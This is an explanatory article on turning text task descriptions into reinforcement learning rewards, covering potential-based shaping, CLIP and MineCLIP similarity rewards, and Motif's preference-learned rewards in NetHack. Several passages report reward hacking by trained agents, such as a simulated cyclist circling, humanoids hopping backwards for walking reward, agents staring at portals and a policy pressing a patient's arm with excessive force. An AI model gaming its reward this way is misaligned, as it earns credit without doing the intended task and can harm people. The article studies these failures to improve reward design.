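# Turning a written task description into a reward function, and why one reward fails on complex tasks

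## What it takes to turn a task description into a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated kitchen, and receives numbers that measure how well it is doing. Training changes the agent to increase the total of these numbers. For most of the field's history, an engineer wrote the rule that produces them, called the reward function, by hand for each task. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to get this rule from a text specification instead. They give a plain sentence, such as "shear a sheep" or "open the drawer", to a model trained on large amounts of text, images or video.

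### A small example

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, uses a bicycle on a short track, with four positions in a row and a goal just past the fourth. The position of the bicycle is the *state*. At each step the rider, who plays the part of the agent, chooses an *action*, forward or back, and the rule for choosing is the *policy*. Each move has a *reward* of −1, except the move into the goal, which pays 100 and ends the episode. The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of all its rewards, in which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

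return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

A rider who starts at the first position and always goes forward gets −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97 without discounting (γ = 1), and 70.19 with γ = 0.9. The *horizon*, the number of steps the task takes, is four here. Discounting has a much larger effect over longer horizons. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 a hundred steps ahead adds less than 0.003 to the return.

Without the −1s, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Such a reward is called *sparse* because it comes only at rare events such as success. Every failed ride has the same return, zero, so the agent has nothing to guide it until it reaches the goal by chance, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. It must then work out which of its moves led to the success, a problem called *credit assignment*. Chance is enough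 on the bicycle track, where a rider who moves at random reaches the goal after about twenty moves. But if a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random choices succeed only about once in a million attempts. The usual remedy is a *dense* reward, which gives feedback on most steps, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

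Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move forward except the one into the goal, which still earns 100. Each move forward now nets 2, each move back still loses 1, and riding straight to the goal earns 106. But a rider who shuttles between two positions gains 1 on every round trip, so with no discount and no time limit, shuttling eventually earns more than 106. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met this problem in 1998, in a passage that Klassen quotes. Their simulated cyclist earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost none for driving away, so it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. This is called reward hacking, which means behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer intended.

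Most real tasks need several such terms. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, lists position, orientation, contact, stability, energy use and safety for a robot that handles objects. Designers typically add these terms together with a weight on each, and any of the weights can set the wrong trade-off. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Under these reasonable-looking values, a driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for parking to have the higher average.

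In practice, designers guess at a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and revise the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors described how they chose their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error. Even with the rewards supplied in standard test suites, an agent can earn much of the reward without doing the task as intended. For HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes scripted policies that collect at least 75% of the reward for walking or crawling by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place.

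Writing rewards by hand also takes a lot of labour. Minecraft is a video game in which the player explores a three-dimensional world, digs up materials and makes tools and buildings from them. It has no score to maximise or storyline to follow, so every task needs a reward from outside the game. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines 1,581 Minecraft tasks whose success a program can check, but it provides dense rewards for only a small subset because of the labour involved. It also includes 1,560 creative tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, for which even a success test is hard to write.

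### Potential-based shaping

One kind of dense reward comes with a guarantee. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. Then, for each move from s to the next state s′, add this to the original reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a position with higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. On the bicycle track, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still gives a net reward of 2, but a move back now gives -4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before any extra reward was added.

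To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra terms over an episode of T steps, discounting each as usual. The potential of every state in between appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not choose the start state s₀, so subtracting Φ(s₀) shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. But it can influence where the episode ends, and it could gain extra reward by finishing in a state with high potential. Müller and Kudenko therefore follow the rule that every terminal state must have potential zero. With the goal at zero, the last move on the track gives a reward of 100 − 9 = 91, and the straight ride returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, as it did at the outset. The same reasoning applies in the middle of an episode, where the expected return of every available action falls by the same Φ(s), so the best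 action does not change.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this, and proved that no other form of added reward carries the guarantee in every environment. The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state, but nobody knows that before solving the task, so designers estimate it. In one of the paper's experiments, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of parts already done and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, so each flag raised the potential by t/5.

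The guarantee applies only when there is an original reward to preserve. Müller and Kudenko have one, a reward of 1 for success, and they use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes text together with images or video, only to learn the potential. If the VLM misjudges some states, learning slows down but the best policy stays the same. When the task description is the only source of reward, an error in the generated reward is an error in the goal itself.

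### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The most direct way to get a number out of a sentence is to measure how well it matches what the agent sees. An *encoder* is a neural network that turns an input (a sentence, an image, a video clip) into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Developers train a text encoder and an image encoder together on pictures with captions, so that the embeddings of a picture and its own caption point in nearly the same direction and those of mismatched pairs do not. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

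cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |u| is the length of u. The result runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the embedding is (3, 4) for "shear a sheep", (4, 3) for a frame with a sheep close by, and (4, −3) for a frame of open sea. All three have length 5. The sheep frame scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the sea frame scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Doubling the sheep frame's embedding to (8, 6) would not change its score, because the score depends only on the embeddings' directions.

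An agent that receives this score as its reward will tend to learn to go near sheep, but it may not learn to shear them, because standing beside a sheep and shearing it can look very similar. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about a robot hand that is close to a cup and one that has a firm grip on it.

### What a model can judge, and from what

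Instead of comparing embeddings, researchers can ask a model which of two situations is closer to the goal, or how close a single situation is. A language model works from text, so the environment has to supply some. NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters, already does this by showing short messages about what just happened. The player descends through levels that the program generates anew for each game, fighting monsters and collecting items, and a game can last many thousands of moves.

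The messages were enough for Motif, an earlier system whose reward encouraged generally useful play. But they gave the language model too little context for the separate rewards in *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), which were for particular behaviours, such as finding a staircase or trading with a shopkeeper. *MaestroMotif* therefore added the player's dungeon level and experience level, along with the difference between the current state and the state 100 steps earlier.

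A VLM can judge images directly. Müller and Kudenko give the VLM two images and the goal in words, and ask it to name what the images have in common, describe how they differ with respect to the goal, and then choose between them. This way, nobody has to translate states into text, but the camera angle and rendering now affect the reward.

Some things that determine success do not show in a picture. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a study in which two of its authors watched videos of trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, their ratings tracked the benchmark's own score well, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, where a simulated robot helps a patient, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The study is small, with only two raters, but the reason is clear,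 because success on Assistax and HumanoidBench depends on quantities such as contact force and forward speed. One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

A bad judgement can have two sources. The first is that the model may misread the video. *RoboReward* (2026) found that VLMs were still far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at judging ordinary images or text, though better models should narrow that gap. The second is that the video may lack information the judgement depends on, such as a force. No model can recover that force from the video, but the model can be given the missing numbers from the simulator.

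### Four routes from text to reward

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of producing a reward from the text specification.

| Route | What else it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Encoders for the text and for what the agent observed or did | A cosine between −1 and 1 for each observation or clip |
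| Learned preferences | A collection of observations, and a model that picks the better of two or declares a tie | A trained network, the preference model, that scores any observation |
| Direct ratings | An observation or a sequence of them, and a model that answers with a number | That number, as a whole number or a decimal |
| Reward code | Named state variables, often the environment's source code | A program, usually a Python function, that computes the reward from those variables |

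The routes differ in when they use the large model. Direct ratings, in their simplest form, require a query to the model for every observation that gets a reward, which takes a lot of compute when training runs for millions of steps. With learned preferences or reward code, the large model can be queried in batches, and a small network or a few lines of Python then compute the reward during training. But reward code needs named variables, which someone has to build if the environment provides only pixels.

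A reward is a *single reward* when one function has to capture the whole task description and train one policy from start to finish, however that function was produced. In December 2024, Klissarov and colleagues wrote in *MaestroMotif* that methods that use a single reward "break apart for complex tasks". In one of the tasks they had in mind, a NetHack agent has to find a side branch called the Gnomish Mines, eat something there once it is hungry, and only then reach a level called Delphi.

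They explain that such a reward is too hard to learn from, because the agent rarely finds the right sequence and, when it does, cannot tell which of its many moves mattered. But the reward could also be wrong. For instance, a reward computed from the current screen alone may be the same at Delphi whether or not the agent went to the Mines first. Better exploration, shaping or a longer training run could help if the reward is right but hard to learn from, whereas training longer on a wrong reward only makes the agent better at something other than the intended task.

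## Rewards from embedding similarity

Embedding similarity needs less machinery than the other three routes. Most systems of this kind build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a text encoder and an image encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP without any further training, and their procedure shows the basic steps:

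1. Write a prompt that describes the goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".
2. Embed the prompt once and store the result, since the prompt stays the same throughout training.
3. Let the agent act, and embed an image of each state it reaches. Systems with a video encoder embed a short clip instead.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each image embedding and the prompt embedding.
5. Transform the score if necessary, for instance by subtracting a baseline.
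6. Give the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward, update the policy, and go back to step 3.

Systems differ mostly in step 5, and the reason lies in how CLIP learned. *Contrastive* training takes a batch of images with their captions and computes the cosine c_ij between every image i and every caption j. The loss for image i, in the form that the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) gives, is

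loss_i = −log [ exp(c_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(c_ij/τ) ]

Here τ, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies the differences between cosines. The fraction in brackets is a probability that is high when the image matches its own caption better than it matches the others. The loss therefore depends only on the gaps between cosines. A correct pair with a cosine of 0.3 gives the same loss as one with a cosine of 0.9 if the wrong pairs are equally far below it.

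*ReCAST* (2026), a paper on training image generators, points out that the cosine similarities between images and texts fall in a narrow positive range in practice. A cosine of 0.25 is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the scores of other sentences on the same image.

### MineCLIP

In 2022 Fan and colleagues adapted CLIP to Minecraft and called the result MineCLIP. They searched the transcripts of YouTube videos for the names of Minecraft creatures, blocks and items, and extracted 640,000 short clips, each paired with the words spoken at that moment. They then continued CLIP's contrastive training on these pairs, updating only the last two layers of the original encoders and adding a part that combines frames.

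During reinforcement learning, MineCLIP embeds a moving window of the agent's latest 16 frames. One version of the model averages the 16 frame embeddings, which loses their order. The other passes them through a small attention network that can use the order. The results below are for the attention version unless noted otherwise.

To get a reward, Fan and colleagues compare the clip with the goal and with several negative prompts, which describe other things the agent might be doing. For "shear a sheep", the negatives include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". The model's output P is the probability that the clip goes with the goal and not with one of the negatives. With N prompts in all, a random guess would be right with probability 1/N. The reward, called DIRECT, is whatever P has above that level:

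r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Suppose the clip has a cosine of 0.25 with "shear a sheep" and 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 with the three negatives, and τ is 0.01. Then P = 1/(1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵) = 0.93, and the reward is 0.93 − 1/4 = 0.68. P is high even though the top two cosines differ by only 0.03. If a change of scenery raised all four cosines by 0.05, a cosine reward would go up, but P would stay the same.

Later papers often describe MineCLIP more loosely. Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, write that it computes the cosine distance between a prompt and a video frame. But they report average scores around 20, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. The scores are probably cosines near 0.2 divided by the temperature, without the comparison against other prompts. They also fall within a narrow band. On "find ocean", five agents averaged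 between 19.8 and 20.5, with standard deviations of about 1, so the score barely distinguished them.

### Why agents stared at things

DIRECT worked well for animals and monsters, which move around, but badly for static objects such as a Nether portal, a gateway to another region of the game. Fan and colleagues found that with the raw probability as the reward, an agent could learn to stare at the object without going closer. This happens because P stays high once the portal fills the view, so the agent collects nearly the maximum reward at every step. At P = 0.9, the agent earns 90 from a hundred steps of staring, and walking up to the portal can add at most 0.1 per step.

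Their remedy, DELTA, rewards only the change in P:

r_t = P_t − P_{t−1}

The agent now earns nothing for continuing to stare after the first glimpse. Over an episode, the intermediate values of P cancel, leaving the final P minus the initial P, as in potential-based shaping with P as the potential and no discount. The full guarantee of potential-based shaping does not apply, because P does not return to zero at the end of the episode.

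DELTA does worse than DIRECT on some tasks. Fan and colleagues compared DIRECT, DELTA and the raw probability on four tasks with farm animals. Agents succeeded at Hunt Cow in 83.5% of episodes with DIRECT and in none with either of the others. At Milk Cow, they succeeded in 64.5% of episodes with DIRECT, 7.6% with DELTA and 8.6% with the raw probability. With DELTA, an agent loses the reward it has gained whenever the cow walks out of view, and the change in P over a single step may be small compared with the noise.

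The failure of the raw probability is more surprising, since DIRECT differs from it only by a subtraction and a cut-off at zero. This may be because killing the cow ends the episode. The raw probability is always positive, so the agent gives up some reward for every step that would have followed, even steps on which the clip looked nothing like hunting. A related effect can occur in CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The episode normally ends when the pole falls, so an agent given any positive reward learns to keep the pole up, whatever the prompt. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this early ending before they tested CLIP.

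### Results on twelve tasks

Fan and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks whose success a program can check and four creative tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each.

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written dense reward | Success signal only | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
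| Shear Sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Combat Spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Combat Zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Combat Pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Combat Enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find Nether Portal | 37.4 | none | none | 26.3 |
| Find Ocean | 33.4 | none | none | 9.9 |
| Dig Hole | 91.6 | none | none | 0.0 |
| Lay Carpet | 97.6 | none | none | 0.0 |

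On the first eight tasks, the MineCLIP agents also received the true success signal from the simulator. With that signal alone, agents scored below 1% on six of the eight tasks, so these rows show that MineCLIP can guide an agent towards a success it would otherwise almost never find. Because the MineCLIP agents had both signals, the rows do not show what an agent can learn from a sentence alone.

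Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.40). But the test covered eight tasks, with large gaps in both directions, so it cannot show that the two are equally good. The hand-written reward did much better on both sheep tasks. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points on Milk Cow.

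Some of the weak results may come from the training rather than the reward. Fan and colleagues trained one agent on all twelve tasks by having it imitate successful episodes from the earlier training. The success rate rose to 73.5% on Shear Sheep but fell to 46.8% on Hunt Cow.

The agent succeeded at Combat Spider 47.8% of the time with the success signal alone, but never when the original CLIP supplied an extra reward (last column), so a misleading reward was worse than no extra reward. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky creatures look too different from the animals in CLIP's training pictures.

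On the four creative tasks, MineCLIP was both the only reward and the measure of whether an episode had succeeded. Its success labels agreed closely with human labels on a separate set of episodes. However, an agent trained to raise a score may find behaviour that scores too highly, and the same score would then count that behaviour as a success. The 97.6% for laying carpet is therefore weaker evidence than the 83.5% for hunting a cow.

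Fan and colleagues found that the reward was also much less reliable early in training, when the agent jerked the camera about and produced clips that looked nothing like the smooth human play in MineCLIP's training videos. They added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy from one step to the next.

### A cosine as the only reward

In a harder test of using a written prompt as the reward, Rocamonde and colleagues trained agents without a success signal. The only reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the current image, and a person judged the outcome. The main task was to make a simulated humanoid robot take up a pose. Rocamonde and colleagues used the first prompt they tried for each pose and trained for 10 million steps.

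Five of the eight poses reached a success rate of 100%: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. Hands on hips reached 64%, while standing on one leg and crossing the arms had a success rate of 0%. An episode lasted 100 steps and counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of them. One of the paper's authors rated 100 episodes from the best checkpoint of four training runs, so the figures show what the method can achieve rather than how reliably it does so.

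The robot's round feet may have made it impossible to balance on one leg. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that these poses failed because CLIP could not detect such small differences.

These tasks suit the method unusually well because a single picture shows whether the robot is kneeling, and the goal is to stay that way. Rewarding every step spent in a state that looks right made the Minecraft agents stare at portals, but it is the right reward for holding a pose. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the risk of a wrong reward grows when tasks are hard to describe in a single prompt, and they suggest specifying such tasks in several steps.

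Success depended on the size of the encoder. On the kneeling task, the success rate was 0% with each of three smaller CLIP models and 100% with the largest publicly available one. The reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with encoder size, but the agent learned nothing useful until the reward was good enough.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, saw the same trend in a simulated house, where an agent had to find, lift and move objects. They compared image-text models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the larger ones recognised success more accurately and produced better agents. Their reward used a probability over prompts, as MineCLIP's does, but made it binary. If the probability of the goal exceeded a threshold, the agent received 1 and the episode ended, so it could not collect more reward by standing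 still. The drawback is that the reward is sparse.

### Prompts and rendering

CLIP works best when the prompt reads like a caption and the simulator's image looks like a photograph. Baumli and colleagues tested several prompt wordings for an agent that opens apps on an Android phone. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [app]". They suggest that captions tend to describe what is in a picture, so a description of the finished state helps more than a command. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) also uses descriptions of the finished state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open".

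Rendering had an even clearer effect. With the humanoid's standard colours and camera, Rocamonde and colleagues got a 36% success rate on kneeling. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. In MountainCar, a toy task where a car must climb a hill, the agent failed with the standard line drawing. When the hill and car had textures, it succeeded every time under most settings.

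Such changes are easy only for a designer who controls the simulator. A designer who has to work with a given camera or a game's own art can change the encoder instead, as Fan and colleagues did with their Minecraft videos.

### Goal-baseline regularization

Much of an image is irrelevant to the goal but still affects the cosine similarity between the image and prompt embeddings. Rocamonde and colleagues propose *goal-baseline regularization* to reduce this effect. The designer writes a second prompt as a baseline that describes the neutral situation, such as "a humanoid robot" for the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". The direction from the baseline embedding to the goal embedding should capture what kneeling adds, so the method reduces the part of the image embedding perpendicular to that direction.

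Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current image, each scaled to length 1. Let L be the line through b and g, and let proj(s) be the point on L closest to s. The reward is

R = 1 − ½ |α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g|²

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine similarity, because |s − g|² = 2 − 2(s · g) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the position along the line affects the reward.

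For example, if g = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and b = (0.8, −0.6, 0), the two differ only in the second entry, so that entry measures kneeling. The closest point on L to any s = (x, y, z) is (0.8, y, 0). In a first image, the robot kneels in front of an odd background, and s = (0, 0.6, 0.8). In a second, it is halfway down in front of a plain background, and s = (1, 0, 0).

| Image | α = 0 (cosine) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
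|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, odd background | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Halfway down, plain background | 0.80 | 0.815 | 0.82 |

Plain cosine similarity gives the higher score to the robot that is only halfway down, because the backgrounds affect the score more than the poses do. At α = 0.5, the robots are already ranked correctly. Setting α = 1 gives the widest gap in this example, but it discards any relevant information that the two prompts don't capture, so Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a parameter to tune.

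Regularization had a modest benefit in the experiments. On the textured hill, it gave the reward a smoother slope towards the top. On kneeling, it brought the reward closer to human labels, mostly for the smaller models. But the five successful poses in the main results used no regularization, and on the three weaker poses it did not help, and larger values of α made the results worse. Regularization can remove a distracting background, but that does not help if the encoder never learned to tell two poses apart.

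### Comparing text with text

Another way to avoid the difficulties with images is to describe the event in words and compare two sentences. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called ELLM, tested mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. At each step, a language model reads a description of the situation and suggests goals, such as chopping a tree that is in view, so there is no single task description. The agent earns reward for achieving any of the suggested goals.

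After each action, a captioner writes a short description of what happened. A text encoder embeds the caption and every suggested goal, and the program finds the highest cosine similarity between the caption and any goal. If this similarity exceeds a threshold T, it becomes the reward. Otherwise, the reward is zero. For instance, with T at 0.9, a highest similarity of 0.95 gives a reward of 0.95, and 0.85 gives zero. The agent can earn a reward for each goal only once per episode. Du and colleagues found this rule essential. Without it, the agent could repeat one easy action for the whole episode.

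ELLM agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with nine for agents given exact, hand-coded rewards for sensible goals. Methods that reward only novelty stayed below three. But about a third of ELLM's rewards went to goals that Du and colleagues classed as lacking common sense. The language model's suggestions also never included making a wooden pickaxe, which hurt performance.

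The comparison depends on the caption. In most of these experiments the captioner read the true state of the game, which gave it exact information that a camera image can't guarantee. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on about 1,700 labelled examples. This captioner often reported achievements that had not occurred, and the agent's performance dropped but remained fairly good. ELLM could tolerate such errors because it used the rewards for exploration before the real task. An agent whose final goal is the caption score would be more likely to exploit them.

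### Rewarding only a new best score

The once-per-episode rule has a counterpart for continuous scores. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, built DECKARD, a Minecraft agent that learns a separate policy for each item it has to collect. They used MineCLIP to guide these policies with the rule

r = 0.005 × max(0, m − 21)

where m is the mean of the last 50 MineCLIP scores. The average smooths out momentary jumps, and the subtraction removes the level that almost any Minecraft scene reaches. The agent receives this reward only when the score sets a new maximum for the episode. It also receives 1 when the item enters its inventory.

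At a mean score of 23, the reward is 0.005 × 2 = 0.01, a hundredth of the reward for the item. An agent that keeps staring at a tree earns nothing once the score stops rising. Unlike DELTA, the rule does not penalise an agent that has to turn away briefly.

Under this rule, each new maximum earns the full amount, not just the improvement, so slow progress earns more reward than a direct jump. A climb through 21.5, 22, 22.5 and 23 earns 0.025 in total, whereas a jump straight to 23 earns 0.01. The effect is minor because the factor is so small, and obtaining the item remains the main source of reward. DECKARD's success at crafting does not show how much the rule contributed, since its policies started from a model already trained on human play.

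### What researchers still use, and what they have replaced

The cosine remains in use in 2026. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives it as the usual formula for rewards from vision-language models and takes it as a starting point for autonomous driving. ReCAST includes it among the rewards for image generators. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses it as one part of a reward for a model that has to describe a video before it answers in character. One version takes the description's highest cosine with any sampled frame. Another scores each sentence against its best-matching frames and averages the results. The image-generation and role-playing rewards use the cosine to measure how well a text fits a picture, which is what CLIP learned to do, rather than whether a robot has made progress.

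Speed is a strong argument for embeddings. Zhang and colleagues report that their CLIP reward takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, while a method in which a model first writes a caption takes about 2 seconds. At those speeds, processing the 10 million steps of the humanoid experiments one at a time would take about 14 hours with the CLIP reward and 231 days with the captioning method.

They also tested how well the score tracks progress, using images from successful robot episodes at known stages of completion. With a penalty for resemblance to the starting image, the CLIP score was right on 72% of the transitions between stages, compared with 67% for the best captioning method. In their training experiments, adding the score to hand-written dense rewards led to faster learning than using the hand-written rewards alone.

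Adeniji, Xie and colleagues had already reported this kind of noise in 2023. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, they plotted scores from three image-text models over expert robot episodes and found that none rose smoothly as the task progressed. They used such scores only to give the agent varied practice, and switched to scripted rewards for the actual tasks.

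In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem partly to the encoder. When they embedded images of five robot tasks from three camera angles, the images grouped by camera rather than by task. In an expert's run of a button-pressing task, the score sometimes fell as the arm approached the button.

MARVL keeps the cosine similarity but adds several corrections. Zhou and colleagues retrain the image encoder on 500 pictures from several angles so that it separates the scene from the viewpoint. They split each task into stages and extend goal-baseline regularization to images, using the direction from the starting picture to a picture of the stage's goal. They also measure the background level of the score over the first 10,000 steps and suppress values near or below it. On eight Meta-World tasks, the agents did about as well as agents trained with the benchmark's hand-written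 reward. However, the method needs much more from the designer than a sentence, including a target picture for every stage. Zhou and colleagues collected these pictures by hand, though they show that other models can generate them.

Other groups retrain the encoders on large collections of demonstration videos. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) describes increasingly complex objectives for this training, and finds that much of the apparent progress could come from differences in data and model architecture.

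Many researchers have abandoned the embedding comparison. Müller and Kudenko describe embedding rewards as very noisy and often poorly aligned with the intended goal. They cite a study that compared several ways to get a reward from a model and found that embedding rewards matched the true objectives badly. Rewards learned from a model's preferences gave the best results, but they were also noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

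## Rewards learned from a language model's preferences

A language model can often pick the better of two events even when it can't give either one a sensible score. If it makes enough of these choices, a small network can learn scores that agree with them, and an agent can train with those scores as its reward. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did this for NetHack. Researchers had been training agents on people's choices in much the same way since at least 2017. Motif replaced the people with Llama 2, an open language model Meta released in 2023.

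### Collecting and labelling messages

NetHack prints a short message on 10–20% of its screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "It's solid stone." To collect varied observations, Klissarov and colleagues trained an existing agent for a billion steps to maximise the game's score. They did this in ten separate runs, saving 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. The roughly ten million resulting observations included no actions or rewards, and the researchers drew 500,000 pairs from them.

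The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 then compared the messages in each pair. The text specification in its prompt was to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. The model first wrote out its knowledge of NetHack, analysed both messages, and then answered 1, 2 or none. If the program found no valid answer, it prompted the model again, and it dropped the pair if the second attempt also failed.

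Some of the reasoning behind these labels was wrong. In one published example, Llama 2 chose a message beginning "There is a staircase up here" over "It's solid stone" because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. But in NetHack, that message means the staircase leads up.

### Turning choices into scores

The preference model r is a small network that reads a message character by character and returns a score. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952, the probability that message a beats message b is

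P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Suppose "The door opens." scores 2 and "It's solid stone." scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the first sentence is preferred with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82.

Training adjusts the network so that Llama 2's actual choices become more probable. The loss for one pair is

- −log P(a ≻ b) if Llama 2 chose a
- −log P(b ≻ a) if it chose b
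- −½ [log P(a ≻ b) + log P(b ≻ a)] if it chose neither

With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if Llama 2 chose the door, 1.70 if it chose the stone and 0.95 if it chose neither. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, so training on ties moves the scores closer together.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The raw scores therefore have no natural zero, so Klissarov and colleagues subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation before using the scores as rewards.

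### Dropping low scores and counting repeats

The agent receives a processed version of the score r(m) for each message m:

reward(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε is the median score, so messages that score below it get no reward. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, including this time.

The threshold removes noise. Many NetHack messages contain almost no useful information, and small differences between their scores mostly reflect Llama 2's mistakes. Without a threshold, the agent would train on those differences at almost every message. But the threshold also stops the reward from separating dull events from bad ones. Two messages about kicking at a kitten or a little dog were among the lowest-scoring, but with the threshold they earn zero, the same as many harmless messages.

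The count keeps the agent from gaining much by repeating one rewarding event. A message with a score of 1.5 gives a reward of 1.5 the first time, 0.19 the second and 0.06 the third. Even endless repetition would give a total of only about 1.8, which is 1.5 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …). ELLM rewards each goal only once per episode for the same reason. Motif counts exact wordings, though, so it treats "$ - 3 gold pieces." and "$ - 4 gold pieces." as different messages.

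Klissarov and colleagues found that the method worked with most settings of the threshold and the exponent but failed without the count. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, since good equipment helps a player. The agent had no actions for using such items in that version of the game, and it looped endlessly trying to benefit from them.

Dividing by the count also makes Motif's reward depend on what has already happened in the episode. It is therefore not a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state or transition.

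### What the agents achieved

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on this reward, either alone or added to a reward from the game. Klissarov and colleagues averaged their main results over ten runs.

Most surprisingly, agents trained only on the learned reward got higher game scores than agents trained directly on the score, and agents trained on both scored higher still. This is partly because the score rewards reaching new levels and picking up gold, so the agent trained on it rushed down the dungeon and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Llama 2's choices killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. It killed its own pet in about 33% of episodes, with wide variation between runs, while the agent trained on the score did so in 99%.

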